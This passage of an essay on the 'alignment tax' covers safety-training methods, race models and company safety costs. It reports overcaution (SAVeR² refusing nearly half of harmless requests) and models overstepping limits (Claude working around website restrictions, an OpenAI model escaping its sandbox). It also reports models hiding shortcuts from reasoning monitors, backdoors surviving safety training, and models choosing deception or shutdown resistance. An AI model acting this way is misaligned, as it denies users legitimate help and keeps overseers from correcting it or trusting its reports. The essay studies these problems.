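Training on example answers alone took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and more than 4 hours with general data. Projection also protects only the abilities that the developer thinks to include. In a separate test using only preference training, protecting only helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.9 percent, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.2 percent but lowered the IFEval score.

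### SAVeR²: correcting only real conflicts

A different group, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, corrects the safety gradient only when it would harm reasoning. If g is the safety gradient and r is the gradient for reasoning problems, the rule is

g̃ = g − [min(0, g · r) / |r|²] × r

When g · r is negative, the two goals conflict and the formula removes the conflict. Otherwise, the minimum is 0 and the gradient doesn't change. In the two-parameter example, this gives the same correction for (1, −2) but leaves (2, 1) unchanged, so the model keeps both improvements.

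SAVeR² is a complete training procedure for reasoning models. The researchers first fine-tune a model on 100 examples of reasoning about whether a request is harmful. They then select problems of medium difficulty and use reinforcement learning with four safety rewards:

- The reasoning explicitly considers whether the request is harmful.
- Neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful material.
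- The answer agrees with the reasoning.
- The answer offers useful advice, even when it refuses.

The model practises mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems at the same time. The researchers call all the rewards verifiable, but the checks differ greatly in quality. A program can check a mathematical answer or run code. For the safety rewards, another language model, GPT-4o, grades the text using written guidelines.

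The researchers tested SAVeR² on models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores on their safety tests and on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

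They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on a test of safe reasoning rose from 47.1 to 78.4, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

These are good results, but they do not support the claim that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the tax. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score barely changed, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The correction also seems to contribute only part of the benefit. Without it, the model scored 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench and 90.6 instead of 93.1 on a mathematics test.

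The procedure compares the safety gradient mainly with the reasoning examples that conflict with it least, in order to preserve more of the safety signal. As a result, the skills that safety training is most likely to damage may get the least protection.

SAVeR² also makes models refuse more harmless requests. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of them on average, and the version after SAVeR² refused 47.7 percent. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.3 percent, but safety on two tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. The main results for the 7-billion-parameter model match the version without this extra training, so the reported ability scores come from a model that refuses nearly half of the harmless requests on these tests. Mathematics and programming benchmarks do not measure such refusals.

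### Rewriting the safety data

Huang and colleagues found that safety training could severely reduce a reasoning model's accuracy. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the wording of the training examples caused most of this loss. Safety datasets usually contain text written by people or other models, and learning to imitate this unfamiliar text may change a model more than learning the safe behaviour requires.

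Their method changes the data and leaves the training procedure alone. They give the model each piece of safety reasoning and each answer, and ask it to express them in its own words. They discard any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or that comments on the task instead of doing it, and use the original text in its place. They then train the model to make the rewritten text more likely by minimising

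loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log π(reasoning, answer | request)

over all N examples. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same formula with the original text.

They tested this on s1.1-7B, which started with an average reasoning score of 57.8 and a safety score of 38.3.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
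| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal. This was the best result, but it still left a tax of 9 points. STAR-1 improved by only 3.4 points.

Xie and colleagues also found that models lost more reasoning ability when training moved them further from their original behaviour, which fits the explanation. But rewriting may also have lengthened the thinking in the training data, because DirectRefusal's examples contain very brief thinking and a model asked to put it in its own words may write more. Some of the improvement could come from the model no longer learning to stop thinking so soon.

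Ten safety examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already distinguish harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse them. If so, large safety datasets may do a lot of unnecessary damage. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further. It alters a model's internal activity so that the model refuses everything, finds the 50 tokens whose probability rises most distinctively as a result, and uses the altered model to teach the original about those tokens only.

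The training uses 100 harmful requests, and setting it up took another 320 instructions. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent, and average ability rose from 68.9 to 69.2. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent. Fifty tokens may be enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but they would hardly be enough to teach a warehouse system to report its deliveries honestly.

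### Starting alignment in pretraining

Unlike the work on refusals, *Alignment Pretraining* deals with deception, seeking power and resisting shutdown. It investigates whether models learn to misbehave partly from reading about AI systems that misbehave. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only what the models read about AI. For one model, they added millions of artificial news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well. These documents made up about 1 percent of that model's training text.

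They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, giving it one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31 percent, and adding the positive documents reduced it to 9 percent. The rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on questions the researchers had not used in writing the documents.

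Much of the difference remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, post-trained models without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for models with them.

The tax was 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven benchmarks. The ordinary model averaged 49 percent, and the model that read the positive documents throughout its training averaged 45 percent. Its scores on two tests of everyday reasoning and elementary science each fell by 11 points, so a developer who needed those skills might disagree that the tax was "minimal". Adding the documents only near the end of the base model's training reduced the average loss to 2 points and kept most of the improvement in alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* reports only one training run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

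The questions come much closer to measuring intent alignment than a refusal test does, but a model can easily answer them well for the wrong reasons. It can learn that good AI characters accept being shut down and choose that answer, yet not behave that way when it has real work to do. The researchers used small models that could not carry out long tasks, so they measured the models' answers rather than their actions.

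### Which research route is this?

Christiano distinguished between making existing algorithms alignable and advancing algorithms that are already easy to align. All of these methods take the first approach, including alignment pretraining, which trains an ordinary language model on different text. They also have some of the generality he wanted. A developer can average the parameters of any model before and after training, and gradient projection works with several training methods. If ordinary models improve, developers can probably keep using both methods.

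Much less published work on the tax follows the second route. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took that route when it tried to understand AI well enough to build a kind that would be easier to align.

Some current work still has this aim. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build an AI system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly proposes using language models only to predict what people would write. Elicit is a more modest example, because it uses ordinary models but makes them easier to supervise by splitting research into steps that users can check.

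Developing a different AI design could achieve more if better training isn't enough for alignment, but researchers who try this have to catch up with much larger companies that keep improving the usual design.

### When people cannot judge the work

All of these experiments depend on someone being able to recognise good behaviour. Contractors ranked InstructGPT's answers, a language model graded the safety of SAVeR²'s reasoning, and *Alignment Pretraining* used questions whose aligned choice was already known. The ability tests also have known answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly face the problems that arise only when aligning systems more capable than people.

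Gradient projection protects selected abilities from the safety training without checking whether that training rewards the right thing. If the judges of a design like Christiano's incomprehensible particle accelerator reward whatever looks convincing, gradient projection will not correct their mistake, and it could even preserve the skills the system uses to fool them.

Better supervision is a separate research problem, and Christiano's amplification is one attempt to solve it. A method that preserves ability would still be useful with a good supervisor, because the model would lose less ability while learning from that supervisor. But perfect benchmark scores and perfect refusals would not show that the supervisor was good enough.

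Canale's experiment found a similar problem even in small models, where backdoors survived general safety training. Averaging or projection might have made that training less damaging to the models' other abilities, but the trainer still wouldn't have known what to look for.

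## Does a lower tax make coordination easier?

Christiano expected that a larger loss of efficiency would make coordination harder, and a simple model with two developers shows when he is right. In that model, lowering the tax reduces what a developer gains by breaking an agreement, and if the tax is low enough, the developers don't need an agreement. Lowering the tax also helps in most published models of AI races, but in some it has little effect and can even do harm.

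### A model with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to align their next system. A system is worth V to its developer, and aligning it costs tV, where t is the alignment tax as a share of the system's value. If only one developer aligns, the other takes g(t) worth of business from it, because the unaligned product is cheaper or arrives sooner. Each unaligned system also has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs each developer L, so it adds an expected loss of pL to both.

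The table shows what a developer ends up with.

| | Rival aligns | Rival does not align |
|---|---|---|
| Developer aligns | V − tV | V − tV − g(t) − pL |
| Developer does not align | V + g(t) − pL | V − 2pL |

If the rival does not align, the developer does at least as well by aligning when

V − tV − g(t) − pL ≥ V − 2pL, which simplifies to tV + g(t) ≤ pL.

The condition is the same in the other column, so the developer's best choice does not depend on what the rival does. It aligns its system even if the rival does not, as long as the total cost, including lost business, is no more than the harm it expects to suffer from its own unaligned system.

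Both developers gain from aligning together, compared with neither aligning, when

V − tV ≥ V − 2pL, which simplifies to tV ≤ 2pL.

This condition is easier to meet because neither developer loses business to the other, and each avoids the danger from both unaligned systems rather than just one.

When the second condition holds and the first does not, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma: both would be better off if both aligned, but each does better by skipping alignment. An agreement can solve the problem if cheating carries a large enough penalty. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and impose a fine F, the expected fine has to cover the gain from cheating:

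qF ≥ tV + g(t) − pL

As an illustration, let V = 100, g(t) = 50t, pL = 10 and q = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Tax | Each developer's gain if both align | Gain from cheating | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | −2.5 | None |
| 8% | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 15% | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 20% | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The developers will align their systems without an agreement if the tax is no more than 6.7 percent, and they gain from aligning together if it is no more than 20 percent. Above 20 percent, they would rather accept the danger. If research cuts the tax from 15 to 8 percent, they still need an agreement, but the necessary fine falls from 25, a quarter of the system's value, to 4. Each developer's gain from the agreement also more than doubles, which gives them more reason to negotiate one.

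Developers who deal with each other repeatedly may not need a fine to keep a bargain. Suppose two developers each release a system every year, and each permanently stops aligning its systems if the other cheats. At a tax of 15 percent, cheating gains a developer 12.5 this year and loses it 5 in every later year. It does better by cheating unless it values next year's profits at 71 percent or more of this year's (12.5 / 17.5). At a tax of 8 percent, that threshold falls to 14 percent (2 / 14). A lower tax therefore lets much more impatient developers keep a bargain, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

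These results depend heavily on g(t). The example assumes that a small tax loses only a little business, but in a race where the first to finish takes nearly everything, even a short delay could be ruinous. Suppose the careful developer loses 15 at any tax above zero. Neither developer would then align alone at a tax of 1 percent, and the agreement would still need a fine of 12. Kokotajlo's scenario of sudden progress, in which a delay of 100 days loses the contest, is such a race. Research on reducing that delay would help there much more than research that only saved money.

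### Racing without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams that cannot make agreements. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity e between the teams, also between 0 and 1, measures how much each one minds losing to a successful rival.

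Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n).

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams and µ = e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

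We can add an alignment tax to this model by letting each unit of safety lower a team's score by t units instead of one. The formula then becomes s = µ / (t × e × n). Halving t from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two teams and reduces it from 80 to 60 percent for five. The lower tax reduces risk here without any agreement between teams. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk also falls in this way when teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. But they assumed that a team's capability is fixed, so no team can respond to a lower tax by building something more powerful.

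Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, arrived at a comparable condition by treating AI development as natural selection. In their model, families of AI systems compete for computing power and money, and the families that get more of them become more common. An aligned system gives up a share c of its resources to provide a service to people. People can give a system a bonus worth a share B of its normal resources. They reward an aligned system with probability a and a self-interested one with probability 1 − a. For any a above one half, selection favours full alignment if

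(2a − 1) × B ≥ c.

With a bonus of 20 percent, people must be at least 87.5 percent accurate to support alignment that costs 15 percent, but only 70 percent accurate if it costs 8 percent. Lowering the cost of alignment therefore allows for less accurate tests, but some test is still necessary. If people hand out bonuses at random, selection does not favour alignment at any cost above zero.

If the bonuses do not cover the cost, some alignment may survive as a kind of insurance. AI systems of the same family can fail together, and people may prefer to restore the ones that have helped them. With a cost of 15 percent, a bonus of 20 percent, an accuracy of 80 percent and a 2 percent chance of a shared failure in each generation, Lo and Zhao's formula gives a family whose systems act in people's interest 37 percent of the time. The figure drops to zero if the family can restore itself even a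 quarter as well as people can restore it, so this protection would weaken as AI systems became more independent. Lo and Zhao also found that selection may favour some alignment, but not enough for humanity to survive.

### When the size of the danger deters nobody

In the two-developer model, developers are more careful when the danger is greater. Doubling pL to 20 doubles the tax they would accept alone, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which the size of the danger makes no difference.

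Two players are competing to deploy the first artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all the intellectual work people can. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the system is aligned and the first player gets its value, V. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

First: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But its expected value is positive only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A player in this region expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because coming second would be worse.

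If I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.5, the region runs from V = 20 to V = 120. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper end to V = 1,020.

A lower alignment tax could allow a player to make its system safer in the same amount of time. If π rises to 0.9 and D is 100, the region runs only from 11 to 22. The players may deploy sooner, since the lower threshold has fallen, but they are much less likely to do so at an expected loss. Agreement also becomes easier. Tan suggests promising the loser a share of the prize, and the share needed to bring the players' choices into line with their joint interest is

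(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

This share falls from 45 percent to 33 percent when π rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A winner would find either share painful, but the smaller one is easier to imagine in a treaty.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a player who holds back does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because the other player deploys an equally dangerous system instead. If holding back gave the other player a reason to hold back too, the danger would matter again. Tan contrasts this result with Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of the period before a race begins. In that model, cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

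*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can respond to each other at any time by changing their speed, up to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's. A firm that keeps level with safety research gives up 1 − g of its possible progress, which is in effect an alignment tax on speed.

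In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is a constant, λ, whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. The outcome depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs:

| Rate of disaster | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting joint restraint |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

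Both cutoffs are proportional to 1 − g. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3. With g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so λ is below both and the firms race. With g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so λ is above both and restraint is stable.

Between the cutoffs, the firms could do better if both held back, but each will race if it expects the other to. An agreement could help here even without a fine, by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to hold back. In another version of the model, the danger starts at zero and grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research. The cutoffs in that version never fall to zero, and if the danger grows slowly enough, the firms race no matter how fast safety research advances.

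Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They were playing a game, with far less at stake than a company or government would have. Still, the result is a reason to expect that the developer in second place will often be the most tempted to skip alignment.

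### Developers who disagree about the danger

Developers act on the loss they expect, which may be far from the true one. If a sceptical developer in the two-developer model puts pL at 3 instead of 10, it will align alone only up to a tax of 2 percent and expect to benefit from a joint agreement only up to 6 percent. At a tax of 15 percent, it has no reason to sign, whatever the penalties for cheating. At 5 percent, it would gain from signing, and a fine of 9 would be enough to deter it from cheating.

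A developer who sees no danger will not voluntarily accept any alignment tax. A government could still compel it to, with a fine of at least 45 if the tax is 15 percent, or at least 3 if the tax is 1 percent. A lower tax therefore lets rivals act together with less agreement about the danger. If the tax were negative, they would not need to agree about the danger, because even a developer who sees none would want the aligned system.

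This reasoning assumes that developers respond to the size of the tax. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, people often assume that developers choose safety measures by weighing the extra safety against the tax, but this is not necessarily true. A company that thinks alignment is a distraction might never find out that the tax has become low. Someone would still have to persuade or require the company to look.

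Developers who take the danger very seriously can also cause trouble if they trust only themselves. Tan calculates a "saviour premium", the extra reason to go first from believing your own system is safer than your rival's. It equals D × (π_self − π_rival). With D = 100, a player who gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's a 50 percent chance has a premium of 10. If deployment also has a cost of 10, the premium fully offsets it, so this player would rather go first with any system worth more than nothing.

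The effect of an alignment breakthrough then depends on who gets it. A company that keeps a method secret has more reason to believe that only its own system is safe, and so more reason to race. Publishing the method would bring the two probabilities closer together and reduce the premium.

### A single holdout

An agreement among most developers may not be enough if one unaligned system can cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were presumably far behind the leading companies, but a complete agreement might eventually have to cover that many parties.

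How much a holdout matters depends on how dangerous each unaligned system is. Suppose there are ten developers, and each unaligned system has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If no developer aligns its system, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65 percent. If a lower tax persuades nine of them to do so, the chance falls to 10 percent. But if each unaligned system is certain to cause a catastrophe, persuading nine of the ten doesn't reduce the risk.

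A holdout also gives the others less reason to be careful. Suppose that, whatever the two developers in the model do, the holdout has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything they value. Their precautions then matter only in the other half of cases, so each developer's expected loss from its own unaligned system falls from 10 to 5, and the largest tax it would accept alone falls from 6.7 to 3.3 percent. If the holdout were certain to destroy everything, they would have no reason to accept any tax, and the size of the danger would deter nobody, as in Tan's race.

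Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much more complete restraint might help than partial restraint. The model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule, it would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and presents the results as an illustration, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

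Lowering the tax partly solves the problem of holdouts. Developers who refuse to align their systems only because of the tax would have less reason to refuse, but those who are hostile, careless or convinced that there is no danger could still hold out. Christiano also argues that easier alignment would make it more likely that most AI systems in use are aligned, and would remove the competitive advantage of misaligned ones. A holdout's system would then face many aligned systems that were at least as capable. This would be reassuring if defence is about as easy as attack, but much less so if a single system could do irreparable damage, for example by releasing a pathogen, before the others could respond.

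### Checking that the others have paid

A lower alignment tax does not make alignment easy to verify. An inspector can count chips or read a company's safety reports, but there is no direct test of whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants.

If inspections cost each of the two developers m, an agreement is worth making only when tV + m ≤ 2pL. With m = 8 and a tax of 15 percent, alignment and inspections together cost each developer 23, more than the 20 it would save. At a tax of 8 percent they cost 16, so the agreement is worthwhile. If m is 15, no agreement is worth making at any tax high enough to need one. Both developers will then align only if the tax falls below 6.7 percent, where each will do so without inspections. Expensive verification is therefore a reason to put more effort into lowering the tax, provided it can be brought that low.

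Inspections can also be less thorough when the tax is lower. If the largest fine a court would impose is 25, inspectors must catch half of all cheats when the tax is 15 percent, but only 8 percent of them when the tax is 8 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh also examined slow detection. In this version of their model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, some time after developing it. The longer this lag, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before the other responds. With α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.75, their formula implies that joint restraint can hold with a lag of up to 0.27 units of time if safety research advances at half the maximum speed. If it advances at 0.6 of the maximum, the limit rises to 0.83. In this example, cutting the loss of speed from 50 to 40 percent roughly triples the longest lag at which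 restraint can hold.

Inspections can also reveal who is winning, which may be dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of disaster of 25 percent if nobody knows anyone's capability, 50 percent if each team knows its own, and 52 percent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh, however, found that openness about internal capabilities makes restraint easier to sustain. The main difference is that their firms can respond when a rival speeds up, while the teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once.

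Mistaken beliefs about a rival can affect a race as much as accurate ones. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a developer who overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, while one who learns that it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while everyone is far from the finish. Near the end, monitoring could set off a sprint, because a player that sees it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win. A lower tax would make that system less dangerous only if the player still took the time to align it.

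### Aligned systems that race for their owners

The AI researcher Andrew Critch raised a different objection in an online exchange with Christiano. They were discussing Critch's story about companies handing more and more of the economy to AI systems until people lose control of it. Critch argued that companies deploy a system once it is reliable enough, rather than as reliable as possible. By default, he thought, "enough" would mean that the system protects its owner's competitive advantage, not that it can take part in a cooperative world that keeps people safe. Many such systems, each serving its own owner, could race to the bottom on how much human control remained.

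Christiano replied that good alignment between each system and its owner would basically prevent the disaster in the story. The owners had accepted less reliably aligned systems because those systems were more capable. They ended up unable to collect any profits from companies they still owned on paper. If alignment had meant giving up less capability, they would have chosen more of it. Christiano also thought that reasonably aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people.

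Critch agreed that alignment mattered, but he thought the problem was a failure to cooperate on it, so solving it would take skill at both alignment and cooperation. He was more hopeful than Christiano that technical research could produce new ways to cooperate. His example of an early step was the smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically and that both parties can inspect.

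Changing the two-developer model slightly shows where each of them is right. Suppose alignment is free, so both developers have aligned systems. Each can still order its system to compete recklessly, perhaps by letting it make important decisions faster than anyone can check them. Giving this order transfers 6 from the rival to the developer and adds an expected loss of 5 to both, so each developer gains 1 by giving it, whatever the other does. If both give it, the transfers cancel out and each is 10 worse off than if neither had.

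The alignment tax is not part of this calculation, so reducing it further would not help. Critch is right that aligned systems can leave their owners in a destructive race. But Christiano's point also holds, because owners who keep control of their systems can still make a deal and order the systems to respect it, which the owners in Critch's story could no longer do.

### How cheaper safety can increase the danger

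People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, a response called risk compensation. The two-developer model leaves this out, because its developers can only choose whether to align a system whose value is fixed. In reality, a developer could use a safety breakthrough to build a more powerful system.

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and their co-authors built a model of this choice, and *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of it. Each developer picks a point on a curve that shows the best performance possible at each level of safety. Suppose a system with a performance of 100 has a 10 percent risk of disaster. After a breakthrough, its developer can either keep the same performance and cut the risk to 5 percent, or raise performance to 110 and leave the risk at 10 percent. If competition pushes every developer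 to 110, each system still has a 10 percent risk of disaster and no developer has gained on its rivals.

Whether this happens depends on how close the developers already are to the limit of what they can build. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the conditions:

- If developers are holding back for the sake of safety, they have room to increase performance, and competition can wipe out the benefit of a small breakthrough.
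- If they are already at a level where more performance would be prohibitively expensive, any safety improvement reduces the risk.
- A large enough breakthrough takes cautious developers to that limit, and further improvements then make everyone safer.

A small breakthrough may therefore do the most good among reckless developers, who have already pushed performance to its limit. Total risk can rise in the model, but only if the breakthrough applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions quite restrictive and thinks this outcome is highly unlikely in practice. It also notes that safety research might move the performance limit, in which case some risk compensation would occur even among reckless developers.

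Risk increases more easily in a race between states. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that can each deploy the most powerful version of a technology they know how to build, deploy a weaker version they understand better, or wait. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. The states gradually learn more, and at the highest level of knowledge the technology is completely safe.

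In one of their examples, the states are only moderately hostile, and the weaker version has a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20 percent, the states do not use it until they have made it safe. They wait while one is ahead, and use the weaker version if the other catches up. If the risk is below about 17 percent, they use the powerful version at every opportunity. Research that cuts its risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore lead states that would have waited, or taken a 5 percent risk with the weaker version, to take a 16 percent risk each time instead. Further improvements would then lower the risk they were already taking.

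Stafford and colleagues proved a result of this kind for two states that are level in the race, provided the weaker version is safe enough and its chance of success is neither too high nor too low. Their calculations suggest that the result often holds when one state is ahead, too. They also assumed that both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. Greater hostility never lowers the risk, but it makes safety research less likely to backfire, because bitter rivals are more willing to use the powerful version anyway. For friendlier rivals, the draft suggests that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the risk substantially.

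This effect depends mainly on developers holding back from something because it is dangerous. A partial solution to alignment could remove their reason for caution before it removed the danger. If they are not holding back, the same solution makes them safer.

Developers can also respond by moving faster. In Gan's model, racing companies start by devoting 5 percent of their computing power to safety. Requiring every company to devote 25 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent. Under the common rule on research effort, the chance is 4 percent. A rule that covers safety work but not speed, like the one in the White House accord of September 2026, does not slow the race in the model because each company still gains as much by speeding up.

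A lower tax might also bring more developers into the race. If it cuts the expected loss from each system from 10 to 5 but the number of developers rises from two to five, the total expected loss rises from 20 to 25. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. They found that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. They also identified a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Additional companies also increase the total risk in Gan's model, in the cases calculated.

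Competition does not always bring in too many developers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) showed that although competition can make firms deploy too early, firms may also delay entering to learn from their rivals' experiments.

A lower alignment tax is most likely to attract new developers where the law requires alignment, because the tax is then part of the cost of entering the market. Where alignment is optional, a reckless newcomer can already avoid the tax, so lowering it reduces one of the newcomer's advantages over a careful company.

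## Who pays the tax today, and why?

AI companies pay most of the alignment tax today, and they largely decide for themselves how much to pay. In the second half of 2026, several of them delayed models or gave up convenient ways of training and testing. Rivals have discussed sharing the burden but have no binding agreement. The main laws on advanced models require developers to test for and report risks, which usually costs far less than holding a model back.

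### What companies give up by choice

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief could copy (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Only part of that delay is alignment tax, because securing the weights does not make the model more aligned.

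Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. He wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. He concedes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere, but argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

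Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model during the 14-day wait, so the company loses only the extra research the new model would have made possible. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, that loss is 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of work at the old pace, and if it would double the pace, the loss is 14 days. Keeping the promise therefore delays research more as AI gets better at AI research, which is also when the wait matters most.

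Other measures restrict how a company tests or trains its models. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites but makes the tests less realistic, so researchers may have to build imitation websites or accept missing some problems.

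Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally broke this rule by penalising a model for taking shortcuts that it mentioned in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Under this policy, Google gives up an easy way to make a model's reasoning look better but keeps a useful source of warnings for its staff. The alignment tax may be very small here, since a model that hides its shortcuts is also a worse product.

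Microsoft has proposed a more direct performance tax. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If 2 percent of tasks can be finished only by breaking a rule, a model that follows the code will fail them, while a rival that breaks the rules may complete them and look more capable. The code would forbid behaviour like Claude's on the websites. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027, so the company has not yet incurred this tax.

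OpenAI gave up development time for safety. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI systems. OpenAI's leaders later described a pause in September that covered both training and testing of its most capable models and came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

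The net cost of a pause is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company in that position can serve its customers with some of the chips that a pause frees, which would recover part of the loss.

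### Why they pay, and what holds them to it

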